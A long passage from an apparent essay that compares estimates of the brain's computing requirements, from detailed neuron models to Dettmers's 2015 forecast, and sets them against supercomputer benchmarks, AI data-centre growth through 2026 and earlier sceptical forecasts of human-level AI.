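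Nearly all of the 53,000 parameters are connections from individual inputs to the hidden layer. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs, as though they lay on the same branch, and passes only 45 branch totals to the hidden layer. This cut the number of parameters to 8,104, and a slightly smaller version worked with 5,329. When the researchers ignored which inputs were neighbours, accuracy fell, so the reduction came from the structure of the dendrites. Herbert and Byrnes had proposed the same reduction for Dettmers's formula.

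All these models use each parameter about once per time step, for a multiplication and an addition. At 1,000 steps a second and 10^11 neurons, the figure for a whole brain is therefore

parameters × 2 × 1,000 × 10^11

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | Spike score (AUC) | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
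| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | at least 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 1,900, though the cell is the same. A forecaster who used the 2020 network to argue for a late date would have had to give up most of the gap three years later.

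The integrate-and-fire neuron in the last row of the table ignores dendrites and predicts this cell's spikes badly. Spieler and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when they removed the hidden layer or left the model with fewer than about ten memory units. The cell is therefore more complicated than a simple unit, but a good model of it needs only about four times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire model.

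Scaling any of these models to a whole brain is crude. Treating every neuron as a large cortical cell makes the totals too high, because more than half are tiny granule cells. But 1,278 inputs is fewer than many cortical neurons have, and none of the totals includes learning. Spieler and colleagues add that the size of the model depends on how close a match is needed. These faults apply to every row, so they don't much affect the comparison between rows.

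### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith surveyed the evidence in 2020, when the convolutional network was the only one of these results available, and concluded that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was a plausible range for matching what the brain does. Carlsmith thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

The range is based on the principle that a model has to reproduce only the signals that a neuron sends to other cells. What happens inside the neuron can affect what a person does only by changing those signals.

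Carlsmith estimated the compute needed for synapses separately from the compute needed for the decision to fire. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal, the synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Firing decisions need 10^13 FLOP/s if each neuron is modeled as a simple artificial unit that updates every ten milliseconds, and 10^17 with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thought this model was more detailed than necessary. Learning adds to these estimates, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected it to do little more than double the compute required.

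The survey also includes an argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that dendrites should add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step a generous ten. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs per update. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, the branches need 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOPs. Combining them at the cell body takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can then do more interesting things with about 11 percent more computation. A tree cannot have more branching points than tips, so even in the extreme case the computation increases only about elevenfold.

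The argument has a gap, which Carlsmith acknowledges. It compares the computation needed per update, but the estimate for synapses counts only the signals that arrive, and most synapses are silent most of the time. If a program has to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not signals arrive, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise that estimate by a similar factor. Carlsmith still considered dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model firing.

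Carlsmith called the convolutional network interesting evidence for very high figures, but gave it limited weight. It was a single unpublished result, its designers expected to find a smaller network, and it predicted voltages and individual spikes more precisely than the brain's tasks might require. Spieler's team has since confirmed that a smaller network is possible. Their best model would put the brain at about 10^18, just above Carlsmith's range but a thousand times lower than the convolutional network's figure.

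Carlsmith notes that the proteins and genes Dettmers left out tend to act slowly. Gene activity changes over minutes, and many chemical signals take seconds to spread, so a program might need to update them far less often than voltages. One estimate in the survey puts a neuron's chemical processing at a million computations a second, or 10^17 a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith does not consider the argument from speed conclusive, because a slow change can depend on variables that a program has to track quickly.

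Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, also warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have been more sympathetic than average to low figures, though the survey includes several neuroscientists who were less sympathetic. Other researchers have published much higher estimates, including two of about 10^21 that count protein interactions or the states of microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

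### The cost of imitating a cell and the cost of its job

Even the smallest model in the table reproduces the output of a particular cell millisecond by millisecond, which an AI may not need to do. If the simulation includes everything that matters about the cell, the computation it uses is an upper bound on the computation needed to do the cell's job. That job may be far simpler, as in Anton's example of the transistor.

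Biologists can describe what a few neurons do. One of Carlsmith's examples is a locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions by responding to objects that grow larger in its view. Researchers think the electrical behaviour of the neuron's dendrites and cell body amounts to logarithms, multiplication and addition. A model of its ion channels would need many equations, but a program that only had to warn of collisions could calculate the logarithm directly.

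The evidence is more mixed for a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms of stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties can produce nearly the same rhythm, which suggests that these details are not critical. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of the biological machinery helps it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models cannot do. A modeller who looked only at the steady rhythm would therefore leave out useful machinery.

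No one knows what cortical neurons do in comparable detail, but in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) tested whether a simulated one could learn a chosen task. They took the same layer 5 cell model that Beniaguev's team imitated, including its NMDA receptors, and trained it to sort patterns of activity across 1,000 synapses into two classes. Although the cell took ten million parameters to imitate in 2020, it did about as well on this task as a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial unit, with one weight per synapse. However, they trained the cell with the perceptron's own learning rule, which made no special use of the dendrites, so the cell may be capable of more.

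Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether one layer 5 neuron can be taught a task that seven-layer networks can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. This should be possible if the neuron is equivalent to such a network. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons do more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the survey, was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

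### Dettmers's case for matching the brain

Upper bounds of this kind support a late date only if AI needs about as much computation as the brain. Dettmers saw this, and his 2015 post argues at some length that AI does need that much. He called it "rather arrogant" to say that we could manage with less because our algorithms are, or will be, better than the brain's. He wrote that we do not know how the brain learns, so we have no grounds to think we can do better.

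His main reason is evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection acts most strongly on the organ that uses the most. He cites research showing that each species has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can support. Humans could support so many only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. Selection has therefore had hundreds of millions of years to get the best possible information processing out of each calorie.

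The brain has many hundreds of types of neuron, arranged in different circuits for different functions, and distantly related species share some of these circuits. Dettmers takes this as a sign that evolution found the best design and kept it. He compares the brain to an AI that carefully combines 10,000 different designs of convolutional network, and doubts that one simple, general design could do as well.

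He also anticipated the objection that computers recognised images better than people did, with much less computing power. In his view, the computers had only learned to name things in pictures. A person who sees someone waving at the far end of a station platform has to work out whether it is the friend they came to meet. Someone looking at an unfamiliar plant may not know its name but can tell roughly how old it is and how much water it needs. He thought computer vision had taken only the first step towards this sort of understanding.

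The argument from evolution is good evidence that the brain uses energy well, but an AI isn't limited to the energy a brain uses. A large data centre draws millions of times as much power, so engineers can use methods that need more energy than an animal could get from food. Saving energy also doesn't always mean doing fewer operations. If a dendrite's chemistry lets it perform an operation with little energy, brains will evolve to use that operation freely, even where a different method would work better on a digital computer.

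Brains also evolved under limits that engineers do not share. They had to be made of living cells, which must grow from an embryo and keep themselves alive, and they could improve only through small changes to a brain that already worked. The best design under those conditions need not be the best design for a chip. And because the brain evolved to keep people alive and help them raise children, it does much that an AI could leave out, such as controlling breathing.

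Dettmers complains that no one can disprove the claim that better algorithms exist, and that the only way to prove it is to produce one. He is right, but his own forecast also depends on an unproven claim, that no algorithm needing much less computation will be found this century. Not knowing how the brain learns is no evidence for that. Carlsmith found a similar disagreement among neuroscientists over the burden of proof. Some start from simple models and ask for proof that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for proof that anything can safely be left out. Because so little is known, whichever side has to supply the proof tends to lose the argument.

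Christiano proposed a more careful version of the matching assumption. He expected that the brain does at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, and that those tasks use most of its resources. If so, a machine that has to do everything people can do would need roughly the brain's computing power, however good its software. This would make brain-compute estimates much more relevant to human-level AI. It still wouldn't justify 10^21, because matching what the brain achieves may take much less computing power than simulating how it does it. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and no one has identified the tasks.

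### Birds, aircraft and where to draw the line

The usual reply to arguments like Dettmers's is that intelligence could turn out to be simple to describe even if the brain is not, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Dettmers attributes a version of this reply to Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. A full description of how a bird flies is extremely complicated, and every detail counts, but a description of how an aeroplane flies needs little more than the flow of air around a wing.

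Dettmers grants some truth in this and agrees that AI will not need to copy everything in the brain. But he asks, "Where do we draw the line?" If a neuron closely resembles a convolutional network, is that already too complicated, and should we look for something simpler?

The question is reasonable, and the comparison with aircraft doesn't answer it. But it is at least as much of a problem for Dettmers, because his estimate depends on where he draws the line. Carlsmith cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. They range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Dettmers drew the line just below the dendritic spike. Leaving out proteins and genes was a sensible way to limit a blog post, but it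 isn't evidence about what intelligence needs. Once he accepts that an AI can leave some things out, 10^21 FLOP/s is no longer a minimum for AI, even if it is a minimum for a simulation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took the comparison further in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. The essay responds to arguments that AI must be far away because the brain is complex, mysterious or efficient. Kokotajlo replies that evolution routinely produces designs with these qualities, even where a simple and wasteful one would work. We should therefore expect to find them in the brain whether AI is near or far, so they are little evidence either way. Birds had all three qualities too, and people still built aeroplanes once engines were powerful enough for their weight to make up for an inefficient design.

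Kokotajlo's argument is a strong objection to inferring a late date for AI from complexity alone, but a weaker reason to expect an early one. Flight was chosen as an example after engineers had achieved it, and they still cannot build a machine that makes copies of itself from food, as any bacterium can. The objection holds even if only some of nature's complicated designs have simple substitutes, because anyone who appeals to complexity then has to explain why the brain is not one of them.

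Byrnes argues that the learning algorithm a brain runs can be much simpler than the tissue that runs it, because cells have to store and combine information using proteins, membranes and genes. To keep a number for an hour, a neuron might use a long chain of chemical reactions, while a computer only has to write the number to memory. A biologist who lists every reaction will be right that the neuron is extremely complicated, but a programmer can implement the algorithm without reproducing those reactions.

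Byrnes also mentions a theory that dendritic spikes in the cortex do little more than combine conditions with "and" and "or". He suspects that they also do other, possibly more complicated things. He calls his case a matter of intuition rather than rigorous argument, and it could fail if some of the biological detail turns out to be part of the algorithm. The NMDA receptor is a good candidate because it affects how a neuron combines signals and, by Dettmers's account, also helps to adjust the strength of synapses. Someone who dismissed it as an implementation detail might lose part of what makes the brain learn well.

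### Artificial networks with dendrites

If biological detail of this kind matters for intelligence, adding some of it to artificial networks should help. Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi tested this in a 2025 paper by arranging a network's units like dendrites, so that each branch received only some of the inputs and passed its result to one cell body. On several standard image recognition tests, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones with far fewer parameters, and they were less prone to memorising their training examples. The dendritic structure made learning more efficient, but the ordinary networks could also do the tasks, so nothing in the experiment suggests that the structure is necessary for learning them.

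Spieler and colleagues found a similar but limited advantage for the ELM neuron when they tested it on machine-learning problems unrelated to imitating a cell. In one, the model received two spoken digits, converted into spikes, and had to output their sum. A single ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters consistently beat an LSTM with 956,000.

They then used a set of tests called the Long Range Arena, in which a model has to connect pieces of information that lie far apart. In the hardest, Pathfinder-X, the model receives an image of 128 × 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and has to determine whether a line joins two dots. The ELM neuron was right 77 percent of the time with about 100,000 parameters. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, did no better than chance in the published results for this test. Two other designs, S4 and Mega, scored 88 and 98 percent with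 about 600,000 parameters each. Both stack many layers of simpler processing and use methods designed for long sequences, and neither has anything like a dendrite.

On an easier version of the test, an ELM neuron with only 3,552 parameters scored 63 percent, while a single layer of S5, a successor to S4, scored 58 percent with 186,000. S5 scored 79 percent with two layers and 95 percent with six. With longer training and a method to prevent memorising, an ELM neuron of about 96,000 parameters reached 82 percent, beating the two-layer S5 network with less than a third as many parameters. Complicated units thus get more out of each parameter when the network is small, but a network of simpler units can outscore a single complicated one by adding layers.

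Spieler and colleagues suggested that layers of ELM neurons might catch up in turn, and researchers have begun to build networks of them. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments that vary the number of memory units in each neuron separately from the number of neurons. As the title indicates, the complexity of the neurons affects how much a network gains from wiring them to match the layout of its sensory input. The same design could measure how many simple neurons it takes to replace one complicated neuron on a given task. Forecasters need that ratio to turn the complexity of neurons into a computing requirement for AI, and they can't get it from the amount of computation needed to imitate a single cell.

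## Turning a figure for the brain into a date

To turn a brain-compute estimate into a year, a forecaster needs to know how fast computers are now and how quickly they are improving. In 2015 Dettmers started from the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, and took its speed to be 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s. His figure for the brain is 1.85 million times larger, so computer speed would have to double about 21 times to reach it.

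Dettmers started from the world's largest supercomputer, which favoured an early date. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when $1,000 would buy the brain's computing power, and a $1,000 computer is always far slower than the largest supercomputer. But Dettmers also assumed a low speed for the machine, Tianhe-2, which favoured a later date. Its official speed was 33.9 petaflops, 58 times his figure.

### LINPACK and HPCG

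The official speed came from LINPACK, the benchmark behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers. A computer running LINPACK solves a huge set of equations in which nearly every variable appears in every equation. Most of the work is multiplying dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few zeros. This suits fast processors because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, or 1,000 operations per number.

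HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) is another equation-solving benchmark, but each of its equations involves only a few variables. Such equations come up when an engineer models heat in a block of metal by dividing the block into small cells, since each cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours. The computer improves its answer step by step, and in each step it does only one multiplication and one addition with most of the numbers. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory or from other parts of the machine.

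Jack Dongarra, who helped create LINPACK and the TOP500 list, proposed HPCG with a colleague in 2013. Dettmers chose it because he thought it was closer to the programs scientists run every day. He considered Tianhe-2 a good example of a machine that ranked first but had little practical use. It ran at about a third of its capacity because its electricity was expensive and its custom hardware needed software that would take years to write.

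The choice of benchmark added almost six doublings. At the slowest growth rate that Dettmers considered, that alone made the date about 18 years later.

### 2037, 2053, 2078 and "beyond 2100"

Dettmers counted 21 doublings from 2015 at three rates. The table adds the usual version of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The last column gives the HPCG record that each rate implies for mid-2026.

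| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Year the record reaches 10^21 | Record implied for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moore's Law", according to Dettmers | 12.6 months (implied) | 2037 | 840 petaflops |
| Average of the previous 60 years | 1.8 years | 2053 | 40 petaflops |
| Moore's law, usual version | 2 years | 2057 | 26 petaflops |
| Growth limited by networks | 3 years | 2078 | 7 petaflops |

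The date of 2037 doesn't follow from Moore's law. Even the faster version people sometimes quote, with a doubling every 18 months, gives 2046 or 2047. Dettmers may have been thinking of supercomputers, which had improved faster because each generation used more chips as well as better ones. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015), the slowest machine on the list improved by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008. At that rate, performance doubles every 13 months, and 21 doublings end in late 2037.

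By 2015 this rate was out of date too. Since 2008 the slowest machine on the list had improved by only 55 percent a year. At that pace, the date would be about 2048. Eight of the ten fastest machines were three or four years old. Dongarra told The Next Platform (2015) that the list was "depressed", so Dettmers's pessimism about supercomputers was fairly common at the time.

He thought 2078 might be "quite accurate", because he expected the speed of the networks that connect chips to become the main limit, and that speed was doubling about every three years. He then suggested that a date beyond 2100 might also be roughly right. His reasons were that 10^21 was a lower bound and that HPCG overstated how fast a supercomputer could run deep learning. He did not calculate the later date. At one doubling every three years, moving from 2078 to 2100 would require a combined correction of about a factor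 of 160.

He was more definite in a reply to a reader, writing that AGI would take at least a century at the current rate of progress and that he expected it to take much longer.

### What Dettmers said about hardware

The dates depend on several claims about hardware that can now be checked. Dettmers wrote that quantum tunnelling would become relevant in 2016 or 2017. Tunnelling lets electrons leak through barriers that should stop them, and it gets worse as circuits shrink. But chipmakers had already been dealing with such leakage since the 2000s, when some insulating layers in transistors became only a few atoms thick. The leakage was a problem, but it didn't stop chips from improving.

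He also expected transistors to approach the size of a handful of atoms around 2025 and thought growth might slow from then on, a theme he returned to in 2020 and 2025. AI chips show no clear slowdown so far. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, shows performance per dollar rising by 49 percent a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

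His claim about networks was much better. In 2015 the company Mellanox had just reached 100 gigabits per second with InfiniBand, a type of link common in supercomputers. InfiniBand has since doubled three times, to 800 gigabits, or once every three to four years. However, the speed of a single link doesn't set the speed of the whole machine, because a computer can have more than one link. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), connects each node through four.

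Dettmers called power the largest hurdle. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 used 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. He compared this with the consumption of 2,000 American homes, but Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt supplies about a million homes would put the figure at about 24,000. He challenged readers to justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer while ordinary people faced power cuts.

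AI companies have since built something very close to that. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, can supply its computing equipment with 1,246 megawatts, 52 times what Tianhe-2 used. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get the site running quickly. Power is still a serious constraint, as the turbines suggest, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

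Dettmers ended his list of obstacles by asking, "Are we prepared to pay the costs?" He evidently doubted that we were. By June 2026 Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion, compared with about $1 billion for Fugaku, one of the most expensive supercomputers.

### Supercomputers by 2026

Dettmers's forecasts have done reasonably well on the benchmark he chose. The HPCG record is now held by LineShine, a Chinese machine that entered the list in June 2026 with 22.0 petaflops. That is 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or 5.2 doublings in 11 years, which is one doubling every 2.1 years. This rate is between those behind his forecasts for 2053 and 2078, and close to the usual version of Moore's law. If it continues, the record will reach 10^21 flops in about 2059, after another 15.6 doublings.

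Growth has slowed recently. Fugaku, which Carlsmith used as an example in 2020, is still third with 16.0 petaflops. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the ten fastest machines had not changed since June and that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever.

LINPACK scores have grown a little faster. LineShine reached 2,198 petaflops, 65 times Tianhe-2's official speed, so the record has doubled about every 1.8 years, almost exactly Dettmers's 60-year average. At that rate, the record would reach 10^21 flops in about 2043.

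### AI clusters by 2026

The largest AI data centres have already passed 10^21 FLOP/s by a different measure, nominal speed. Epoch AI calculates a site's nominal speed by adding up what all its chips could do if none ever had to wait, and expresses the total as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same speed.

The figure depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and less exact. The LINPACK and HPCG benchmarks use 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so their builders mostly use 16 bits, or 8 where they can. An H100 can nominally do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits and half as many at 16.

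Matching Dettmers's figure at 8 bits takes the equivalent of 543,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic, passed this in March 2026, when it reached 690,000. At 16 bits the requirement is 1.09 million, and Colossus 2 reached an estimated 1.11 million in June 2026. That is only just enough, and Epoch AI's estimates for the largest sites can easily be wrong by 30 percent. The estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable than most because SpaceX disclosed the number and type of chips in a company filing. That estimate has since risen to 1.475 million, or 1.46 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, became the second to pass 10^21 FLOP/s at that precision in November 2026, with the equivalent of an estimated 1.02 million H100s.

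Large training runs typically achieve around a third of their chips' nominal speed at 16 bits, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. For example, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. If training lasted 100 days, it averaged 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 30 percent of the nominal speed of the 200,000-chip cluster where xAI trained it.

At a third of its nominal speed, Colossus 2 would achieve about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, half of Dettmers's figure. A site would need the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s to reach the full figure. Meta's Hyperion is likely to get there first, as Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. These comparisons assume that one program uses the whole site, but companies often divide a data centre among many jobs, and Colossus 2 currently serves three companies.

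| Measure | Precision | Latest figure (FLOP/s) | Doubling time | Year it reaches 1.075 × 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG record | 64 bits | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.1 years | about 2059 |
| LINPACK record | 64 bits | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.8 years | about 2043 |
| Largest AI site, a third of nominal speed | 16 bits | 4.9 × 10^20 | 7 months | about 2028 |
| Largest AI site, nominal speed | 16 bits | 1.5 × 10^21 | 7 months | 2026 (June) |
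| Largest AI site, nominal speed | 8 bits | 2.9 × 10^21 | 7 months | 2026 (March) |

### Why the dates differ by decades

SoftBank's CHIE-4, one of the machines in the HPCG ranking, shows where the difference comes from. It is an AI cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, about 4,000 of them judging by the core count in the list. Their combined nominal speed at 16 bits is about 10^19 FLOP/s. On LINPACK the cluster scored 1.35 × 10^17, roughly 70 times less, mainly because these chips are much slower at 64 bits. On HPCG it scored 3.8 × 10^15, another 36 times less, because the chips spent most of their time waiting for data. The cluster's nominal speed is therefore more than 2,500 times its HPCG score, a difference of over 11 doublings.

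The rest of the difference is size. Government laboratories, which own many of the top supercomputers, have not spent on the scale that AI companies have. If an HPCG score grew in proportion to nominal speed, Colossus 2 would score about 550 petaflops, which is 25 times LineShine's score but still about 2,000 times below 10^21. The real score would probably be lower, because larger machines lose more time to communication and many of the site's newer chips are worse at 64-bit arithmetic.

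The companies with the largest AI sites also have little reason to enter these rankings. None of the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks is among the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 list. When LineShine took first place, experts told Reuters that this did not make it the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). LineShine came fourth on a benchmark designed to be closer to AI work.

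Dettmers chose HPCG even for AI because of how neural networks are commonly trained on many chips. Each chip works through its own share of the examples, and then all the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights. He argued that this exchange needs so much network speed that some supercomputers would run deep learning more slowly than a desktop computer. If he was right, HPCG would overstate the speed of these machines at deep learning, and his dates would be too early.

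This turned out to be wrong by a large factor. Grok 4's training ran on average about 2,600 times as fast as the current HPCG record if it lasted 100 days, and nearly 1,000 times as fast if it lasted nine months. At LineShine's HPCG speed, the same training would take about 720 years. Chips take about as long to exchange their changes whether each has worked through ten examples or ten thousand, so engineers can give each chip more to do between exchanges. They can also send the changes for one layer while the chips are still working on another. The rest of training is mostly multiplication of dense matrices, which is much closer to LINPACK than to HPCG because the chip applies each weight to many examples at once.

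HPCG is also a poor match for Dettmers's own model of the brain, which does far more operations on each number. In each cycle, his formula has a neuron perform 62.5 million operations on 50,000 input values and 1,250 filter weights. That is over 1,200 operations per number, about as many as in the LINPACK example. A simulation that handled each synapse once per time step would do only a few operations per number, so memory would limit its speed, much as it does on HPCG. But its total would also be far below the 10^21 that Dettmers combined with HPCG's low speed.

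The HPCG record may still be useful for forecasting whole brain emulation. A program that follows the brain's actual wiring has to look up a separate value for each of hundreds of trillions of synapses, and the connections are too irregular to pack into dense matrices. Slow progress in memory and networks is therefore more of a concern for copying a brain than for building an AI.

Dirk Bruere, the reader who had brought up Landauer's limit, pointed out the difference in a comment on the post. He wrote that hardware for neural networks was on a steep "More than Moore" curve, and guessed that the curve would level out in 10 to 15 years.

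### How far an error moves the date

A thousandfold error in an estimate of the brain's compute is about ten doublings, which moves the date by 30 years at one doubling every three years. The dates in Dettmers's post are therefore very sensitive to his disputed model of the neuron. With the same starting point and doubling time, an estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, about what the smallest good model of a cortical cell implies, gives 2047. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 2017, and a single H100 nominally reaches that figure at 16-bit precision.

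The faster computing grows, the less the estimate matters, as Kurzweil argued in 2000.

| What grows | Doubling time | Years added by a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed, according to Dettmers | 3 years | 30 |
| HPCG record since 2015 | 2.1 years | 21 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 17 |
| Capacity of the largest AI site since 2024 | 7 months | 6 |
| Computation used to train leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4 |

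Training compute has grown very fast. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records from before Dettmers's post produced a language model in December 2014 and took 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Grok 4, from July 2025, took 1.7 million times as much. That is almost 21 doublings, the number Dettmers needed, in under 11 years.

The 1.7-million-fold increase is in total training computation, which also goes up when computers run for longer. Epoch AI divides the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three parts. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.53 times as long. Only the first two raise FLOP/s, the unit used for brain-compute estimates. Together they multiply speed by about 2.4 a year, and at that rate a thousandfold error in a brain-compute estimate shifts the date by about eight years.

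Better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training computation. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips and using them for longer, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Dettmers expected slow growth mostly for reasons of physics and engineering, which applied best to individual chips, memory and links. Those reasons didn't limit the number of chips a company could buy in the same way.

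Budgets have limits too, though. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow a thousandfold in a little over four years. At the current trend, the cost of a training run would rise about 200-fold in that time. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers could use a larger share of existing chips for training, but this would help only for a while. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027.

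Power sets a similar limit on single sites. Suppose the proteins and genes Dettmers left out raise his estimate a thousandfold, to about 10^24 FLOP/s. If the largest site kept doubling its computing capacity every seven months, it would reach that nominal speed in about 2032. But if its power use also kept doubling every ten months, it would need well over 100 gigawatts by then, more than ten times the peak demand of New York City.

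The short delays in the table therefore apply only while spending and power keep growing quickly. If spending stopped growing, buyers could rely only on better performance per dollar, and a thousandfold error would again mean a delay of about 17 years.

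## Forecasts that said the brain must be understood first

In October 2011, Allen and Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that neuroscience was moving too slowly for a singularity by 2045. Their main point was that a computer as fast as the brain would still need software to make it intelligent. Other sceptics made similar arguments in the same few years, though some were writing about uploading or brain implants and gave no date for AI.

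### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves doubted that any exponential trend lasts for ever, but they worried more about software than about hardware. They thought a singularity would require much smarter programs, not just existing programs running faster, and that writing them would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). They thought scientists had only begun to develop this understanding.

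They expected progress to stay slow because of what they called the complexity brake. According to their definition, quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They thought the brain was a clear case, because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more". They also said that breakthroughs came at irregular intervals. According to AI Impacts, one of their examples was the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses through use.

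Understanding of the brain could grow linearly even if research effort grows exponentially. In a toy model, each level of detail takes twice as much work to explain as the level above it, and the amount of work neuroscientists can do doubles every five years. They would then explain one new level every five years. This leads to a late date for AI only if many levels still have to be explained, and Allen and Greaves did not estimate how many.

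They thought copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because anyone copying it would still have to know how each part behaves. They compared a map of the brain's wiring to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the analogy.

The only date they gave was 2045. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts reads the argument as also ruling out human-level AI by 2045. That reading seems fair, because every step of the argument concerns software that could match a brain.

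### Shermer's worm and Loeb's receding goal

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave a much longer timeline. In January 2012, he wrote in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that AI matching human intelligence was "centuries away". His main evidence was the neuroscientist Christof Koch's remark that we were still clueless about how the roundworm *C. elegans* "thinks". The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of their connections since 1986. Shermer called the human mind billions of times more complex and concluded that explaining it and reproducing it in a computer must be far beyond us.

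Koch was talking about what biologists could explain, and Shermer added the estimate of centuries himself. To get from one to the other, Shermer had to assume that engineers can't build something as clever as a person until biologists can explain something as simple as a worm. The column's opening example, IBM's program Watson, counts against this assumption. Watson beat the best human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and its designers built it without first having to explain how the worm works. Shermer objected that Watson did not feel triumphant or know in any real sense that it had won. But a machine might do every intellectual task a person can without anyone having settled whether it is self-aware.

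Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, relied more directly on the complexity of neurons. In June 2015, a month before Dettmers published his estimate, he granted in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* (Loeb, 2015) that engineers could nearly fit as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons. But he wrote that each neuron handles information in a way that is "vastly more complex than one transistor or logical gate". A logic gate is a circuit that combines a few on-or-off signals into one. He expected engineers to eventually make electronic neurons that worked like the ones biologists described in 2015, but by then biologists would be studying subtler details nobody had yet observed.

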